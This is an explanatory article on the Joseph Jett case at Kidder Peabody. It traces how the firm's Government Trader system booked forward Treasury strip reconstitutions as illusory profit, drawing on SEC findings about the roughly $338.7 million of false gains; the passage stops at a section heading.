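# Joseph Jett and the false bond-trading profits at Kidder Peabody

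## What did Jett's desk at Kidder Peabody trade?

Joseph Jett was a bond trader at Kidder, Peabody & Co., a New York securities firm owned by General Electric (GE). Between November 1991 and March 1994, he entered thousands of instructions in the firm's computer to exchange US Treasury bonds for the separate payments that make them up, or the reverse. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, processes such exchanges as a clerical service that produces no gain or loss, but Kidder's computer recorded them as profitable trades. The firm reported about $264 million of profit on a trading ledger that had lost $74.7 million. Kidder based Jett's pay on the reported profit, promoted him twice and named him its Man of the Year. It fired him on 17 April 1994, and GE took a $210 million after-tax charge against its first-quarter earnings. Jett denied any wrongdoing.

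Most of the detail comes from a case that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, opened against Jett in January 1996. An administrative law judge heard about two dozen witnesses over 19 days and ruled in the SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998). Both sides appealed, and the SEC's commissioners reviewed the whole record again in the SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004). The judge and the commissioners agreed that Jett had deceived his employer but disagreed about whether securities fraud law covered what he did.

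### Bonds and strips

A Treasury bond is a loan to the US government. The holder receives a fixed interest payment, called the coupon, every six months and gets the face value back when the bond matures. A bond with a face value of $1 million and an 8 percent coupon pays $40,000 twice a year. The government now sells bonds with terms of 20 or 30 years, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Bonds*, but in Jett's day Treasury bonds included any with an original term of ten years or more.

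Bonds trade between coupon dates, and whoever holds the bond on the next date collects the whole payment. The buyer therefore pays the seller accrued interest, which is the seller's share of the coupon for the part of the six months that the seller held the bond. If the $1 million bond is sold halfway between two coupon dates, the buyer owes $20,000 of accrued interest on top of the price, and the firm records the two amounts separately in its books.

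Since 1985 the Treasury has also let dealers split a bond into its separate payments, under a programme called STRIPS. Each interest payment, and the repayment of principal, becomes a security of its own, called a strip. The U.S. Treasury's *Separate Trading of Registered Interest and Principal of Securities (STRIPS)* gives the example of a bond with ten years left to run. It has twenty interest payments and one principal payment remaining, so it can be split into 21 strips. A new 30-year bond can be split into 61.

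A strip pays nothing until it matures, so it sells for less than the amount it will pay. At a yield of 7 percent a year, a strip that will pay $1 million in ten years costs about $508,300. One year later, if the yield is still 7 percent, the same strip is worth about $543,900. This rise towards face value as maturity approaches is called accretion. It takes the place of interest, and in this example it averages a little under $100 a day.

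A strip's price follows accretion only if other things stay equal. If the yield rises to 8 percent over the year, the strip is then worth about $500,200, less than the buyer paid, despite a year's accretion. The SEC judge noted that the further off the maturity, the more likely interest rates are to outweigh the effect of accretion on the price.

Strips have no coupon dates, so they have no accrued interest. Their price includes all the interest, whereas a whole bond's accrued interest is counted separately from its price. The false profits arose from this difference in bookkeeping.

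Strips suit institutions that owe known sums on known dates. Michael Fleming and Or Shachar, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, name pension funds and insurance companies as buyers in Liberty Street Economics' *Stripping STRIPs Trading Activity* (2026). Fleming and Shachar put trading in strips at $5.6 billion a day in the year to June 2025, compared with $739 billion for Treasury notes, bonds and inflation-protected securities.

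### The exchange with the Federal Reserve

Stripping a bond means exchanging it for its strips. The reverse, exchanging a full set of strips for the whole bond, is called reconstitution, or "recon" among traders. The U.S. Treasury set up the facility for recons in 1986. A dealer who wants a recon must hand over every strip that has not yet matured. For the ten-year bond in the Treasury's example, that means all 21 strips at the start, or the 11 that remain after five years.

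Neither exchange changes what the dealer is owed. A dealer who strips the $1 million bond above gives up a security that pays $40,000 every six months and $1 million at the end, and receives 21 securities that together pay the same sums on the same dates. The pieces may at times trade for slightly more or less than the whole bond, but a dealer profits from that difference by buying one and selling the other to somebody else, not from the exchange itself.

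The Federal Reserve Bank of New York handled the paperwork. Kidder was one of about 40 primary dealers, firms designated to trade government securities with the Federal Reserve, and it sent its securities through its clearing bank, the Bank of New York. The SEC judge found that the Federal Reserve required delivery by 11:30 and completed the exchange about three hours later. It charged a standard processing fee, which the Treasury has since dropped, according to its *Treasury-Fedwire Fee Schedule* (2022). The SEC commissioners added that the Federal Reserve accepted no instructions for a future date, a point on which much of the case depends. A dealer could request a recon and have it within about a day, but could not book one for the next month.

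To enter a recon in Government Trader (GT), Kidder's system for government bonds, a trader gave the bond, the quantity and the type of exchange. He entered no price or counterparty, because a recon has neither. Jett therefore had no need to invent a buyer, and The Independent's *Phantom profits on Wall Street*, published the week after the dismissal, was wrong to describe the alleged scheme as the resale of strips to a buyer who did not exist.

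### How a desk makes, finances and protects its money

Jett worked on the zero-coupon desk, named for securities like strips that pay no coupon. The desk bought and sold them for customers and earned the small gap between its buying and selling prices. It also traded for the firm's own account, looking for differences between the price of a bond and the total price of its strips. If the strips cost less than the bond, a trader could buy the strips, sell the bond, and use a recon to turn the strips into the bond he had to deliver. This is called arbitrage, and its margins are thin in such a busy market.

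The trade date is the day on which two parties agree on a price, and the settlement date is the day on which securities and money change hands. Treasury trades normally settle one business day after the trade date, but the parties can agree on a later date, which makes the trade a forward trade. The seller of a strip then holds it for longer and charges for the accretion over that time. At a 7 percent yield, the strip that costs $508,300 now would fetch about $516,900 for settlement in 90 days.

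At the end of each day, a securities firm marks its holdings to market, which means it values them at current market prices and books the change as that day's profit or loss, even if it has sold nothing. If the desk buys a strip for $508,300 and the price closes at $509,000, the firm books a gain of $700. A trader's reported profit is largely a running total of these changes.

A trading desk holds far more securities than the firm could buy with its own money, so it borrows against them in the repurchase, or repo, market. It sells the securities and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Financing $10 million of strips overnight at 3 percent costs about $830. At a 7 percent yield, the same strips accrete by about $1,850 a day, and the difference is the carry. Kidder had a separate repo desk that handled this financing and also borrowed securities when a trader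 had gone short, meaning he had sold securities he did not own.

**Hedging with bond futures.** A desk that owns strips loses money when interest rates rise. To offset this risk, it can sell bond futures, which are contracts to deliver bonds at a fixed price on a later date. The seller gains when bond prices fall. If a rise in rates takes $50,000 off the value of the strips and the desk gains about $50,000 on the futures, it roughly breaks even. The hedge usually costs money. The SEC commissioners explained that when short-term interest rates are below long-term ones, the futures price tends to rise as the contract nears its end, which loses the seller money.

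### The firm and Jett's superiors

GE bought 80 percent of Kidder in 1986 for $620 million. An insider-trading scandal came to light soon afterwards, and Kidder paid a penalty of about $26 million and set up a compliance system to detect fraudulent trading. It lost $53 million in 1989 and $54 million in 1990. GE then took over the remaining 20 percent in a $550 million bailout, after which Kidder reported profits for 1991, 1992 and 1993. The SEC judge quoted this history from a federal appeals court. PaineWebber, another securities firm, acquired Kidder's key assets in December 1994, not long after Jett's dismissal.

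Jett's desk was part of the Government Desk, which traded all kinds of Treasury and other government securities. The Government Desk was one of twelve trading desks in Kidder's Fixed Income Division, which traded bonds and other debt and employed about 750 people.

Melvin Mullin ran the Government Desk when Jett arrived. He had been at Kidder since about 1988 and supervised Jett directly until taking another post in February 1993, according to the SEC order that settled the case against Mullin, *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett, and Melvin Mullin* (1996). He knew the trade well and had designed GT with Mike Benatar, a Kidder programmer.

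Mullin's superior was Edward Cerullo, who had joined the firm in about 1979 and headed the whole Fixed Income Division from 1986 until July 1994. Jett reported directly to Cerullo from February 1993, according to the SEC settlement *In the Matter of Edward A. Cerullo* (1996). Cerullo had a dozen desks to oversee, so he passed specific questions to his staff, especially his assistant David Bernstein, the division's manager of business development. Bernstein, who had never worked as a trader, often had to look into Jett's results when they puzzled people at Kidder.

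### Jett's career

Jett, born in 1958, took bachelor's and master's degrees in chemical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked for some years as an engineer and completed an MBA at Harvard in 1987. He then traded mortgage-backed securities at Morgan Stanley for about two years and at First Boston for about one, and both firms let him go. The SEC commissioners noted that he had already used computers to devise trading strategies in those jobs. After a period out of work, he was hired by Kidder in July 1991 at a salary of $75,000 to work in a different market from mortgage-backed securities.

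Jett began trading in August 1991, and his ledger showed a loss that month. It showed profits in September and October, but Mullin thought them too small because the desk's target was $1 million a month. In October Mullin gave him a negative review. His bonus for the year was $5,000, which Mullin described as very low, and Jett understood that the firm was unhappy with him. He booked his first forward recons in November.

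Jett's reported profits rose quickly from early 1992. In June Mullin rated his performance outstanding, called him "one of the best STRIPS traders in the business" and doubled his salary. The SEC judge found that Jett's hard work, drive and discipline had also impressed his superiors. According to The Independent, he would roar at subordinates who displeased him.

The timeline below follows the judge's findings. The Commission gives different dates for two events. It places the $5,000 bonus in October 1991, together with the negative review, and the promotion to senior vice president at the end of 1992. The four profit figures add up to $264 million, the total Kidder reported. Each of the two large bonuses was a little over 6 percent of that year's reported profit. Kidder awarded $11.4 million in bonuses for 1992 and 1993 but deferred part of both. It paid $8.21 million, including withheld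 tax, and never paid the rest.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 1991 | Kidder hires Jett as a vice president at $75,000 a year |
| July to December 1991 | Reported profit of $787,000 |
| December 1991 | Bonus of $5,000 |
| June 1992 | Salary rises to $150,000 |
| October 1992 | Promotion to senior vice president |
| Full year 1992 | Reported profit of $32.5 million |
| December 1992 | Bonus of $2.1 million |
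| February 1993 | Jett succeeds Mullin as head of the Government Desk |
| Full year 1993 | Reported profit of $150.7 million |
| December 1993 | Bonus of $9.3 million; Kidder names Jett its Man of the Year |
| January to March 1994 | Reported profit of $80.1 million |
| 17 April 1994 | Kidder fires Jett |

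## How did Kidder's computer record a profit on an exchange that made none?

Government Trader (GT) recorded each recon as two trades, a sale of the strips and a purchase of the bond, and let the trader choose when they would settle. It priced the strips for that later day, when they would be worth more, and then valued them at the current, lower market price. The difference appeared on the trader's screen as profit. This profit roughly equalled the interest the bond would earn between the day of the entry and settlement, and it shrank daily, reaching zero on the settlement date.

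### How GT represented an exchange

GT ran separately from the computers that kept the firm's books. Traders used it to compare similar securities, find ones that looked cheap or expensive, manage risk and follow their profit through the day. It held a market price for each security. Traders updated some of these prices themselves, and GT estimated others from their usual relationship to the updated ones. The SEC judge found nothing to suggest that Jett entered improper prices. The false profits therefore did not come from overstating the value of a holding, and checking his prices against the market would not have exposed them.

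For a real trade, the trader typed in the agreed price and the counterparty. A recon has neither, so GT assigned the entry to an internal account reserved for recons and calculated the prices itself. It then treated the recon much like any sale and purchase. Until the settlement date, the desk's inventory showed a short position in the strips and a long position in the bond, as if the desk owed the strips and was due to receive the bond. The SEC commissioners observed that these positions were imaginary if Kidder did not own the strips.

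This was a reasonable way to track securities. A real recon does leave the desk with fewer strips and more bonds, and recording it as a sale and a purchase on the same day would keep the inventory correct and show almost no profit or loss. The false profit came from the settlement date.

GT set settlement for the next business day unless the trader changed it. At first, traders could choose the same day or two or five business days ahead, but an upgrade in November 1992 let them enter any future date. In a real trade, the settlement date is part of the agreement and affects the price, but in an exchange, Kidder's repo desk used it only to know when to have the securities ready for the Federal Reserve. A short delay could help the desk collect the strips, although the commissioners found that the desk generally needed no more than two business days.

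The Federal Reserve took no forward instructions, so a recon entered in January for settlement in April did not commit anyone to anything. It was only a record in Kidder's computer of an exchange the firm might request in April.

### How GT priced the strips

The commissioners gave the rule behind GT's prices in a footnote. For any exchange, GT made the two sides equal:

**total price of the strips = price of the bond + interest due to accrue from the trade date to the settlement date**

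GT applied the rule in four steps:

1. It projected the bond's price on the settlement date, assuming that the bond's yield would not change.
2. It added the interest that would accrue by then.
3. It calculated a price for each interest strip on the same date, again at an unchanged yield.
4. It subtracted the interest strips from the total in step 2 and assigned the remainder to the principal strip.

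The principal strip was thus a balancing figure. Its price was whatever made the strips add up to the bond plus interest.

The judge described the first step differently, saying that GT used the bond's price for next-day settlement instead of projecting it forward. The two descriptions give practically the same result for a bond whose coupon equals its yield, because such a bond trades at its face value, or par, and stays there as long as its yield doesn't change.

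The two descriptions give slightly different prices for a bond above par, because its price drifts down towards face value as maturity approaches. A 20-year bond with a 10.25 percent coupon and a 7 percent yield costs about $134.70 per $100 of face value today and would cost about $134.48 in 90 days. On $100 million of these bonds, the strips' total price would be about $220,000 lower under the commissioners' description than under the judge's. That difference has little effect on the size of the false gain, because the bonds would earn about $2.5 million of interest over the same 90 days. The commissioners put the gain at essentially the interest that would accrue.

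GT's rule was correct about value on the settlement date, when a set of strips should be worth about as much as the bond plus its accrued interest. Kidder recorded a profit because that interest raised the recorded sale price of the strips but not the recorded purchase price of the bond, since a bond's price excludes accrued interest. The desk therefore appeared to have bought the bond at fair value and sold the strips for more than they were worth.

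The risk manager Falkenstein (2003), in *Lessons From The Kidder-Jett Debacle of 1994*, explained the error more briefly by saying that Kidder's accounting treated a zero-coupon bond like a coupon bond. This is true of how Kidder compared prices. At an unchanged yield, a par bond has the same quoted price in 90 days as it has today, so comparing prices for the two dates creates no false profit. A strip's price rises over those 90 days, and the comparison records the whole rise as profit. But GT did price strips as zero-coupon bonds, including their accretion up to the settlement date. Kidder's systems then compared that price with a price for the wrong day.

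### One recon from entry to settlement

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a trader enters a recon of $100 million of a new 30-year bond with an 8 percent coupon, for settlement in 90 days. The bond trades at par and has no accrued interest yet, and every strip also yields 8 percent. The interest due over the 90 days is:

$100 million × 0.08 × 90/365 = $1.97 million

GT adds this amount to the price of the strips. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the bond's price excludes accrued interest.

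| | Market value today | GT's price for settlement in 90 days | Recorded gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 interest strips, sold | 90.5 | 92.3 | 1.8 |
| Principal strip, sold | 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| All 61 strips, sold | 100.0 | 102.0 | 2.0 |
| Whole bond, bought | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The desk has apparently sold strips for $102 million that it could buy today for $100 million. The judge found that choosing a bond, entering the recon and checking the effect on profit took about 10 to 14 seconds. GT showed a single running profit total for all the desk's transactions, including futures, so the trader would see that total jump by about $2 million. The total left out the cost of financing the desk's holdings.

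Nobody had agreed to pay the $102 million, so Jett's entries were not contracts. In GT they looked like contracts for forward sales of strips, and Black (1994), in *How Kidder tore dollars 210m strip off profits*, described them that way three days after the dismissal.

Each evening, Kidder's systems revalued the strips at current market prices. As the strips accreted, buying the ones the desk had supposedly sold would have cost more, so the gain shrank. The commissioners called this daily loss "negative accretion". In the example, it comes to about $22,000 a day.

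| Days since entry | Market value of the strips | Gain still on the books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100.00 million | $1.97 million |
| 30 | $100.66 million | $1.32 million |
| 60 | $101.32 million | $0.66 million |
| 90 | $101.97 million | None |

The table assumes constant interest rates, but a change in rates would make little difference to the gain. If rates rose, the strips would fall in value, which would look like a profit on the short position. The bond would fall by about the same amount, and the loss on the long position would cancel that profit. The gain left on any day is therefore approximately:

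**remaining gain = face value × coupon rate × days left until settlement ÷ 365**

The commissioners found that GT recorded this gain whether or not Kidder owned, bought or borrowed the strips, or ever delivered them to the Federal Reserve. A trader could also cancel the recon before settlement by entering a stripping instruction for the same bond, amount and settlement date, which is called a pair-off. If he did so on day 60 of the example, no securities would move, and a trading loss would immediately erase the remaining $660,000.

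### What made the gain larger

The amount of the bond, its coupon rate and the number of days to settlement determined the size of the gain. Doubling the amount or the number of days doubles the interest. The formula gives the following gains on the day of entry.

| Amount of the bond | Coupon | Days to settlement | Approximate gain on entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 8% | 1 | $22,000 |
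| $100 million | 8% | 7 | $153,000 |
| $100 million | 8% | 90 | $1.97 million |
| $200 million | 8% | 90 | $3.95 million |
| $100 million | 12% | 90 | $2.96 million |
| $200 million | 11.625% | 203 | $12.9 million |

Before the upgrade of November 1992, the most a trader could gain from $100 million of this bond was roughly the amount in the seven-day row, because five business days usually span seven calendar days. A large enough recon could still produce a large gain, but the gain would disappear within days. Once traders could enter any date, the same recon could produce a gain many times as large, which would take months to disappear.

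The last row uses the terms of a real entry, which the judge took from the calendar notebooks where the repo desk tracked coming exchanges. It was a recon of $200 million of an 11⅝ percent bond, entered 29 weeks before it was due to settle on 8 June 1993. If GT priced the recon as the judge and the commissioners described, it recorded nearly $13 million of profit on this one entry, more than the desk's original target for a full year.

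A forward stripping instruction had the opposite effect. GT recorded it as a sale of the bond and a purchase of the strips, again at the strips' higher price for the settlement date. With the bond in the example, the desk would seem to have paid $102 million for strips worth $100 million. GT would record an immediate loss of about $2 million, then gains of about $22,000 a day until the loss was gone. The flaw therefore did not favour profits over losses. If a trader entered two opposite instructions together for the same bond, amount and settlement date, their effects would have cancelled out. To show an immediate profit, he had to enter recons rather than stripping instructions, or make his recons larger or longer-dated than his stripping instructions.

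### From the trader's screen to the regulators

The profit shown on the trader's screen also reached the firm's accounts. For each exchange, GT produced a trade ticket listing the securities, prices and dates, and staff entered the tickets into a second system, called Tandem. Tandem updated the desk's positions during the day. In the evening, it received closing prices from GT, compared them with the strips' recorded sale prices and replaced GT's first estimate of the gain with its own. From about 6:30 each evening, the data moved to an IBM mainframe, which held all of the firm's trading records.

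The accounting systems recorded each exchange as separate trades. A recon of a new 30-year bond, which the trader entered as one item, became 62 trades: one purchase of a bond and 61 sales of strips. The trade ticket did not show the resulting profit, and GT kept no permanent record of it. To work it out from the daily trading journal, someone would have had to find all 62 entries, which the journal listed separately by security, and make a calculation for each.

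Tandem and the mainframe supplied the figures for the G1 ledger, the account in which Kidder recorded trading by Jett and the traders under him. They also supplied the figures for the firm's daily profit reports, income statements and FOCUS reports, the financial reports that US securities firms must file with their regulators. Kidder filed its FOCUS reports each quarter with the New York Stock Exchange, which passed them to the SEC. The SEC's settlements with Cerullo and Mullin listed nine inaccurate FOCUS reports, from the quarter ending 26 March 1992 to the quarter ending 31 March 1994.

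### Why a system built for real trades did this

GT also recorded profits early on real forward trades, but in those trades a customer had agreed to pay for the strips. In 1993, for example, dealers sold strips forward to municipalities that wanted to set money aside for future debt payments, with delivery typically one to four weeks away. The dealer could buy the strips immediately for less than the municipality had agreed to pay and hold them until delivery. Booking the whole difference on the first day was premature because the dealer still had to finance the strips until then, but some of the recorded profit could turn into cash when the municipality paid.

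With a forward recon, GT calculated the same kind of difference, although no customer had agreed to pay it. The system partly corrected for this by making the strips' sale price equal to the bond plus interest on the settlement date, so the gain from an exchange had to fall to zero by that date. Unlike a real trade at a good price, an exchange could not leave a lasting profit. The commissioners cited this feature when they rejected Jett's argument that Kidder had simply chosen to recognise profits early.

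Kidder compared the strips' recorded sale price with their current price, so its daily accounts showed a gain that disappeared only as the settlement date approached. Comparing the sale price with the strips' expected price on that settlement date would have shown no gain from the start. The judge found that generally accepted accounting principles required an adjustment for planned exchanges that had not yet happened. Kidder had no written policy that made traders responsible for requesting one.

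The judge concluded that a single forward recon had a minimal effect on the accuracy of the firm's books, because its later losses cancelled its initial gain. But it could still distort the profit reported for a particular period. If a trader entered the $100 million recon on 1 December for settlement on 1 March, about $1.3 million of the gain would remain at the end of the year. That amount would count towards that year's profit and come off the next year's profit by March. To keep the reported total from falling back, the trader would have to enter new recons before the old gains ran out.

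## How did gains that vanished add up to $338 million?

The SEC commissioners put Jett's illusory profit at nearly $338.7 million, which was the gain still on the books in late March 1994 from exchanges that had not yet settled. The sum of every gain GT recorded would be much larger, because it would include gains that had already shrunk to nothing by their settlement dates. In any month, the illusory profit was roughly the gain on new recons minus the shrinkage of the old ones, so Jett could report a profit only while he added gains faster than the earlier ones disappeared.

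### Why the entries had to grow

Suppose a trader enters $100 million of 90-day recons every day, weekends included, on bonds with an 8 percent coupon. Each recon adds $1.97 million to profit on entry, and that gain then shrinks by about $22,000 a day. The combined daily loss is small at first, but on day 30 the 29 earlier recons together take about $640,000 off that day's profit. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

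| Day | Recons open | New gain | Loss on older recons | Profit reported that day | Total gain on the books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.97 | 0.64 | 1.34 | 49.6 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.97 | 1.29 | 0.68 | 79.6 |
| 90 | 90 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 89.8 |
| 91 onwards | 90 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.00 | 89.8 |

From day 91, the trader still enters $100 million a day but reports no new profit. He has $9 billion of recons open and about $90 million of gain on the books, and he must keep entering recons to hold it there. If he stops, the $90 million disappears over the next 90 days, starting with a loss of $1.97 million on the first day.

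To book another $90 million over the following 90 days, he has to enter $200 million a day, and in the 90 days after that, $300 million a day. Volume therefore has to keep rising just to hold profit constant, and has to rise faster and faster for profit to grow. Any real trading losses raise the required volume further, because new gains have to cover them too.

The settlement date matters more here than it does for a single recon. A longer recon starts with a larger gain and also stays open longer, so more recons are open at once. For a steady daily amount, the total levels off at about:

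**amount entered per day × coupon rate × (days to settlement)² ÷ 730**

Trading $100 million a day can keep only about $600,000 of false profit on the books if each trade settles in seven days, but nearly 150 times as much if each settles in 90 days.

### From five business days to 203 days

Jett worked under the five-day limit for his first year of forward recons. Traders at Kidder entered only about $2 billion of exchanges in December 1991, according to the SEC commissioners. From January to October 1992, exchanges added about $17 million of illusory profit to the ledger. The commissioners put the ledger's total profit for those ten months at more than $25 million, and the SEC judge put it at $27.8 million. By either figure, at least $8 million came from real trading and interest, so the recons were inflating a real profit at that stage.

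The November 1992 upgrade removed that limit, and Jett entered his longest recon, 203 days ahead, the same month. The judge listed several long recons from the repo desk's notebooks. Three were for $200 million each, and the formula from the previous section gives their approximate gains.

| Settlement date | Coupon | Weeks ahead | Approximate gain on entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 May 1993 | 12% | 18 | $8.3 million |
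| 18 May 1993 | 12% | 25 | $11.5 million |
| 8 June 1993 | 11⅝% | 29 | $12.9 million |

Together, these three entries would have produced $32.7 million, slightly more than the profit Kidder reported for the desk in all of 1992. Judging from the settlement dates, Jett or a trader working for him entered the 25-week and 29-week recons in the second half of November. About $19 million of their gain would still have been on the books on 31 December, nearly half of the $40.4 million in illusory profit that the commissioners found for 1992.

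Meanwhile, the ledger went from a real profit of at least $8 million at the end of October to a real loss of nearly $8 million by the end of December. The desk therefore lost about $16 million or more in two months while still reporting a profit.

Jett also chose bonds with high coupons. The judge found that the average coupon was 10.25 percent on his exchanges and 8.03 percent on his customer trades. For the same amount and settlement date, the higher coupon adds about 28 percent to the gain.

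In the first half of 1993, the ledger showed a profit of $66.7 million, of which $58.5 million was illusory and $8.2 million came from real trading and interest. Subtracting these figures from the commissioners' totals for the year leaves a real loss of $55.7 million from July to December. The exchanges added $139.7 million of illusory profit in those six months, so the ledger still showed a profit of $84 million.

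After 17 May 1993, nobody entered a recon in Jett's ledger dated more than 95 days ahead. Jett and Bernstein later disputed the reasons. With this shorter maximum, Jett could raise the total only by entering larger amounts or choosing higher coupons. The value of exchanges in the ledger was twice that of real trades in 1992, nine times in 1993 and 21 times in the first quarter of 1994.

| Month | New exchanges entered at Kidder |
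| --- | --- |
| December 1991 | About $2 billion |
| August 1993 | $50 billion |
| March 1994 | $664 billion |

Falkenstein gave totals of $273 billion for 1992, $1,567 billion for 1993 and $1,762 billion for the first three months of 1994, but did not state their source. The last total averages $587 billion a month, which is plausible compared with the commissioners' figure for March.

### The balance-sheet reduction

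Most of the increase in volume came after August 1993, partly because of the search for more profit and partly because Kidder decided to shrink the assets on its balance sheet before the end of September. Kidder wanted an unsecured line of credit from a group of banks, and the SEC commissioners thought it was trying to look either more profitable for its size or less dependent on borrowing. The SEC judge called the reduction "window dressing", the accounting term for making a firm's finances look better than they are.

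Jett's desk was an obvious place to cut inventory. By mid-1993, its positions made up 19.5 percent of Kidder's assets and 6.8 percent of GE's, although some of those positions were imaginary because of the recons. Cerullo planned to cut $26.2 billion from the Fixed Income Division's inventory by the end of September, including about $5 billion of strips. Bernstein gave Jett targets for that quarter and the next two.

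From September, Kidder's balance sheet included only positions that had settled or would settle the next day. This initially made Jett's position look bigger. He held real strips and was short of real bonds, while his open recons counted as the opposite positions, so the two had partly cancelled out in the inventory figures. Once the balance sheet excluded forward entries, the real strips appeared in full.

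Jett described his response in three steps. The commissioners noted that James Rizzi, who handled Jett's exchanges on the repo desk, gave a broadly similar account.

1. In mid-September, he used very large next-day recons to turn strips into bonds, which reduced both his holding of strips and his short position in bonds.
2. He entered forward stripping instructions that would restore the strips in the first week of October, after the reporting date.
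3. Before most of those instructions settled, he paired them off with recons and entered new stripping instructions for later dates.

The third step was a "pair-off roll-forward", which kept the strips from returning to the balance sheet all at once. It required new entries each time the old ones came due, which alone would have multiplied the volume. Jett and Bernstein disagreed about whose idea it was.

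Timing mistakes made the reported assets jump. Kidder's system still treated an entry as forward the day before it settled. If Jett cancelled a forward stripping instruction one day before settlement, the recon that cancelled it was a next-day entry and went on the balance sheet. The stripping instruction stayed off, so the balance sheet showed only one of two offsetting entries. Kidder's accountants noticed such jumps in December 1993.

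### Two ways to pair a long recon with a short stripping instruction

The programme created a new problem for Jett because GT recorded an immediate loss on every forward stripping instruction. On $5 billion of bonds with a 10.25 percent coupon and seven days to settlement, the loss would be almost $10 million. It would disappear within the week but return each time he rolled the position forward. Jett said he therefore entered a smaller recon on the same day with a later settlement date, typically 90 days ahead, so that its gain would offset the loss.

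The SEC's enforcement staff presented evidence of a different pattern, in which Jett matched a longer-dated recon with a shorter-dated stripping instruction for the same amount of the same bond. The judge's example was a 90-day recon followed by a series of seven-day stripping instructions. While both entries were open, the desk's inventory looked flat because one recorded a sale of the strips and the other a purchase. The profits did not cancel out, because the recon carried 90 days of interest and the stripping instruction only seven.

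The table compares the two patterns, again with an 8 percent coupon. In both, the trader enters a recon of $100 million for 90 days. In the equal-size pattern, he also enters a stripping instruction of $100 million for seven days. In the offsetting pattern, he makes the stripping instruction large enough to cancel the whole initial gain, which takes about $1.29 billion:

$100 million × 90 ÷ 7 = $1,286 million

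The results below are in millions of dollars and assume that he enters nothing else.

| Days since entry | Gain left on the recon | Loss left, equal size | Net profit, equal size | Loss left, offsetting | Net profit, offsetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.97 | 0.15 | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 1.82 | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1.82 | 0.00 | 1.82 | 0.00 | 1.82 |
| 30 | 1.32 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 0.00 | 1.32 |
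| 90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The equal-size pattern shows a profit of $1.82 million immediately. The offsetting pattern starts at zero, as Jett said it should, but reaches the same profit after a week because the loss on the large stripping instruction shrinks by about $282,000 a day while the gain on the recon shrinks by only $22,000. Pairing off the stripping instruction early would make the profit appear sooner, since a pair-off reverses all of the remaining loss at once.

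The commissioners explained this effect in a footnote answering Jett's claim that his long recons merely neutralised losses. They said that even if he had matched every initial loss exactly and entered no other forward recons, he would still have reported large profits in the short term, and the recons' later losses would have taken months to offset these profits.

These leftover profits accumulate if a trader repeats the offsetting pattern every week. A trader who rolled $5 billion of stripping instructions forward each week, with the 10.25 percent average coupon, and offset each new loss with a 90-day recon would have about $58 million of false profit on the books after three months. Keeping the full $338.7 million on the books this way would take about $29 billion of new stripping instructions a week. Kidder's volume in March 1994 was large enough for that, so the totals alone are not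 enough to determine how much of the profit came from each pattern. They do weaken Jett's claim that the offsetting entries were neutral.

From September 1993 to March 1994, the ledger showed a profit of about $142.1 million. This combined $193.2 million of illusory profit from exchanges with a $51.1 million loss from real trading and interest.

### More recons than strips to fill them

The commissioners found that Kidder had $38 billion of unsettled exchanges at the end of August 1993 and $112 billion six months later. Few of the exchanges outstanding by then would ever reach the Federal Reserve.

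| Period | Share of exchanges paired off |
| --- | --- |
| December 1991 to August 1993 | 8% to 46% |
| September 1993 to early 1994 | 92% to 97% |

The earlier pair-offs happened because, by late 1992, there were so many recons that Rizzi sometimes could not find the strips in time. The repo desk told traders to cancel the exchanges it could not fill. After September 1993, Jett routinely paired off most exchanges, and Rizzi assumed a pair-off unless Jett told him otherwise.

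Delivery had become impossible for at least one bond. Each recon needs the principal strip of that specific bond, and the Treasury publishes how many of those strips exist. The SEC judge compared that count with Jett's open recons for the 11¾ percent bond maturing in November 2014. At month-ends from July 1993 to March 1994, the open recons required at least as many principal strips as existed, and at one point 3.8 times as many. The SEC commissioners added that the open stripping instructions for an 11¾ percent bond would have required more whole bonds than existed.

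In theory, Kidder could have reused the same strips for several recons by stripping the bond again after each one. GT accepted the entries even though this would have required Kidder to first own every such strip in the world, including those that pension funds and insurers were holding to maturity.

In late March 1994, Cerullo ordered Jett to settle or pair off the forward exchanges. Jett agreed but did not, so Bernstein and the division's risk manager removed them, and the ledger recorded a loss of more than $300 million. Since no recent recon had run for more than 95 days, all the gains they removed came from recons entered since late December. In about three months, Jett had replaced all the gains outstanding from the previous year and added about $100 million more.

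### What GE's auditors reconstructed

On 15 April, two days before Kidder dismissed Jett, GE asked its corporate audit staff to analyse his trading. Kidder's existing month-end report listed open forward trades without profit figures. The auditors used a new version that calculated the unrealised profit or loss on each security. They could then separate the effect of the exchanges from the results of real trading and interest.

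Jeffrey Bornstein, the GE audit manager who supervised the work, testified that exchanges made up about 90 percent of the ledger's activity. He also found a correlation of −0.87 between Jett's real and illusory results, where −1 would mean that one always fell as the other rose. The commissioners took this as evidence that Jett used recons to hide his losses, and noted that he entered fewer new recons when his real trading was profitable. Part of the correlation may have come from the size of his positions, because Kidder's financing and hedging costs rose with the number of strips it actually bought for his recons.

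The next table gives the results in millions of dollars. The commissioners published figures for 1992, 1993 and the whole period, so the row for 1991 and early 1994 is the total minus the other two years. Small differences come from rounding.

| Period | Reported profit | Illusory profit | Real trading and interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 32.5 | 40.4 | −7.9 |
| 1993 | 150.7 | 198.2 | −47.5 |
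| July to December 1991 and January to March 1994 | 80.9 | 100.1 | −19.3 |
| Whole period | 264.0 | 338.7 | −74.7 |

Nearly all of the $100.1 million is from 1994. At the average coupon, the $2 billion of exchanges entered in December 1991 could not have left more than about $4 million on the books at year-end, even if all of them had been recons with a full week to run.

### Why accounts of the case give different totals

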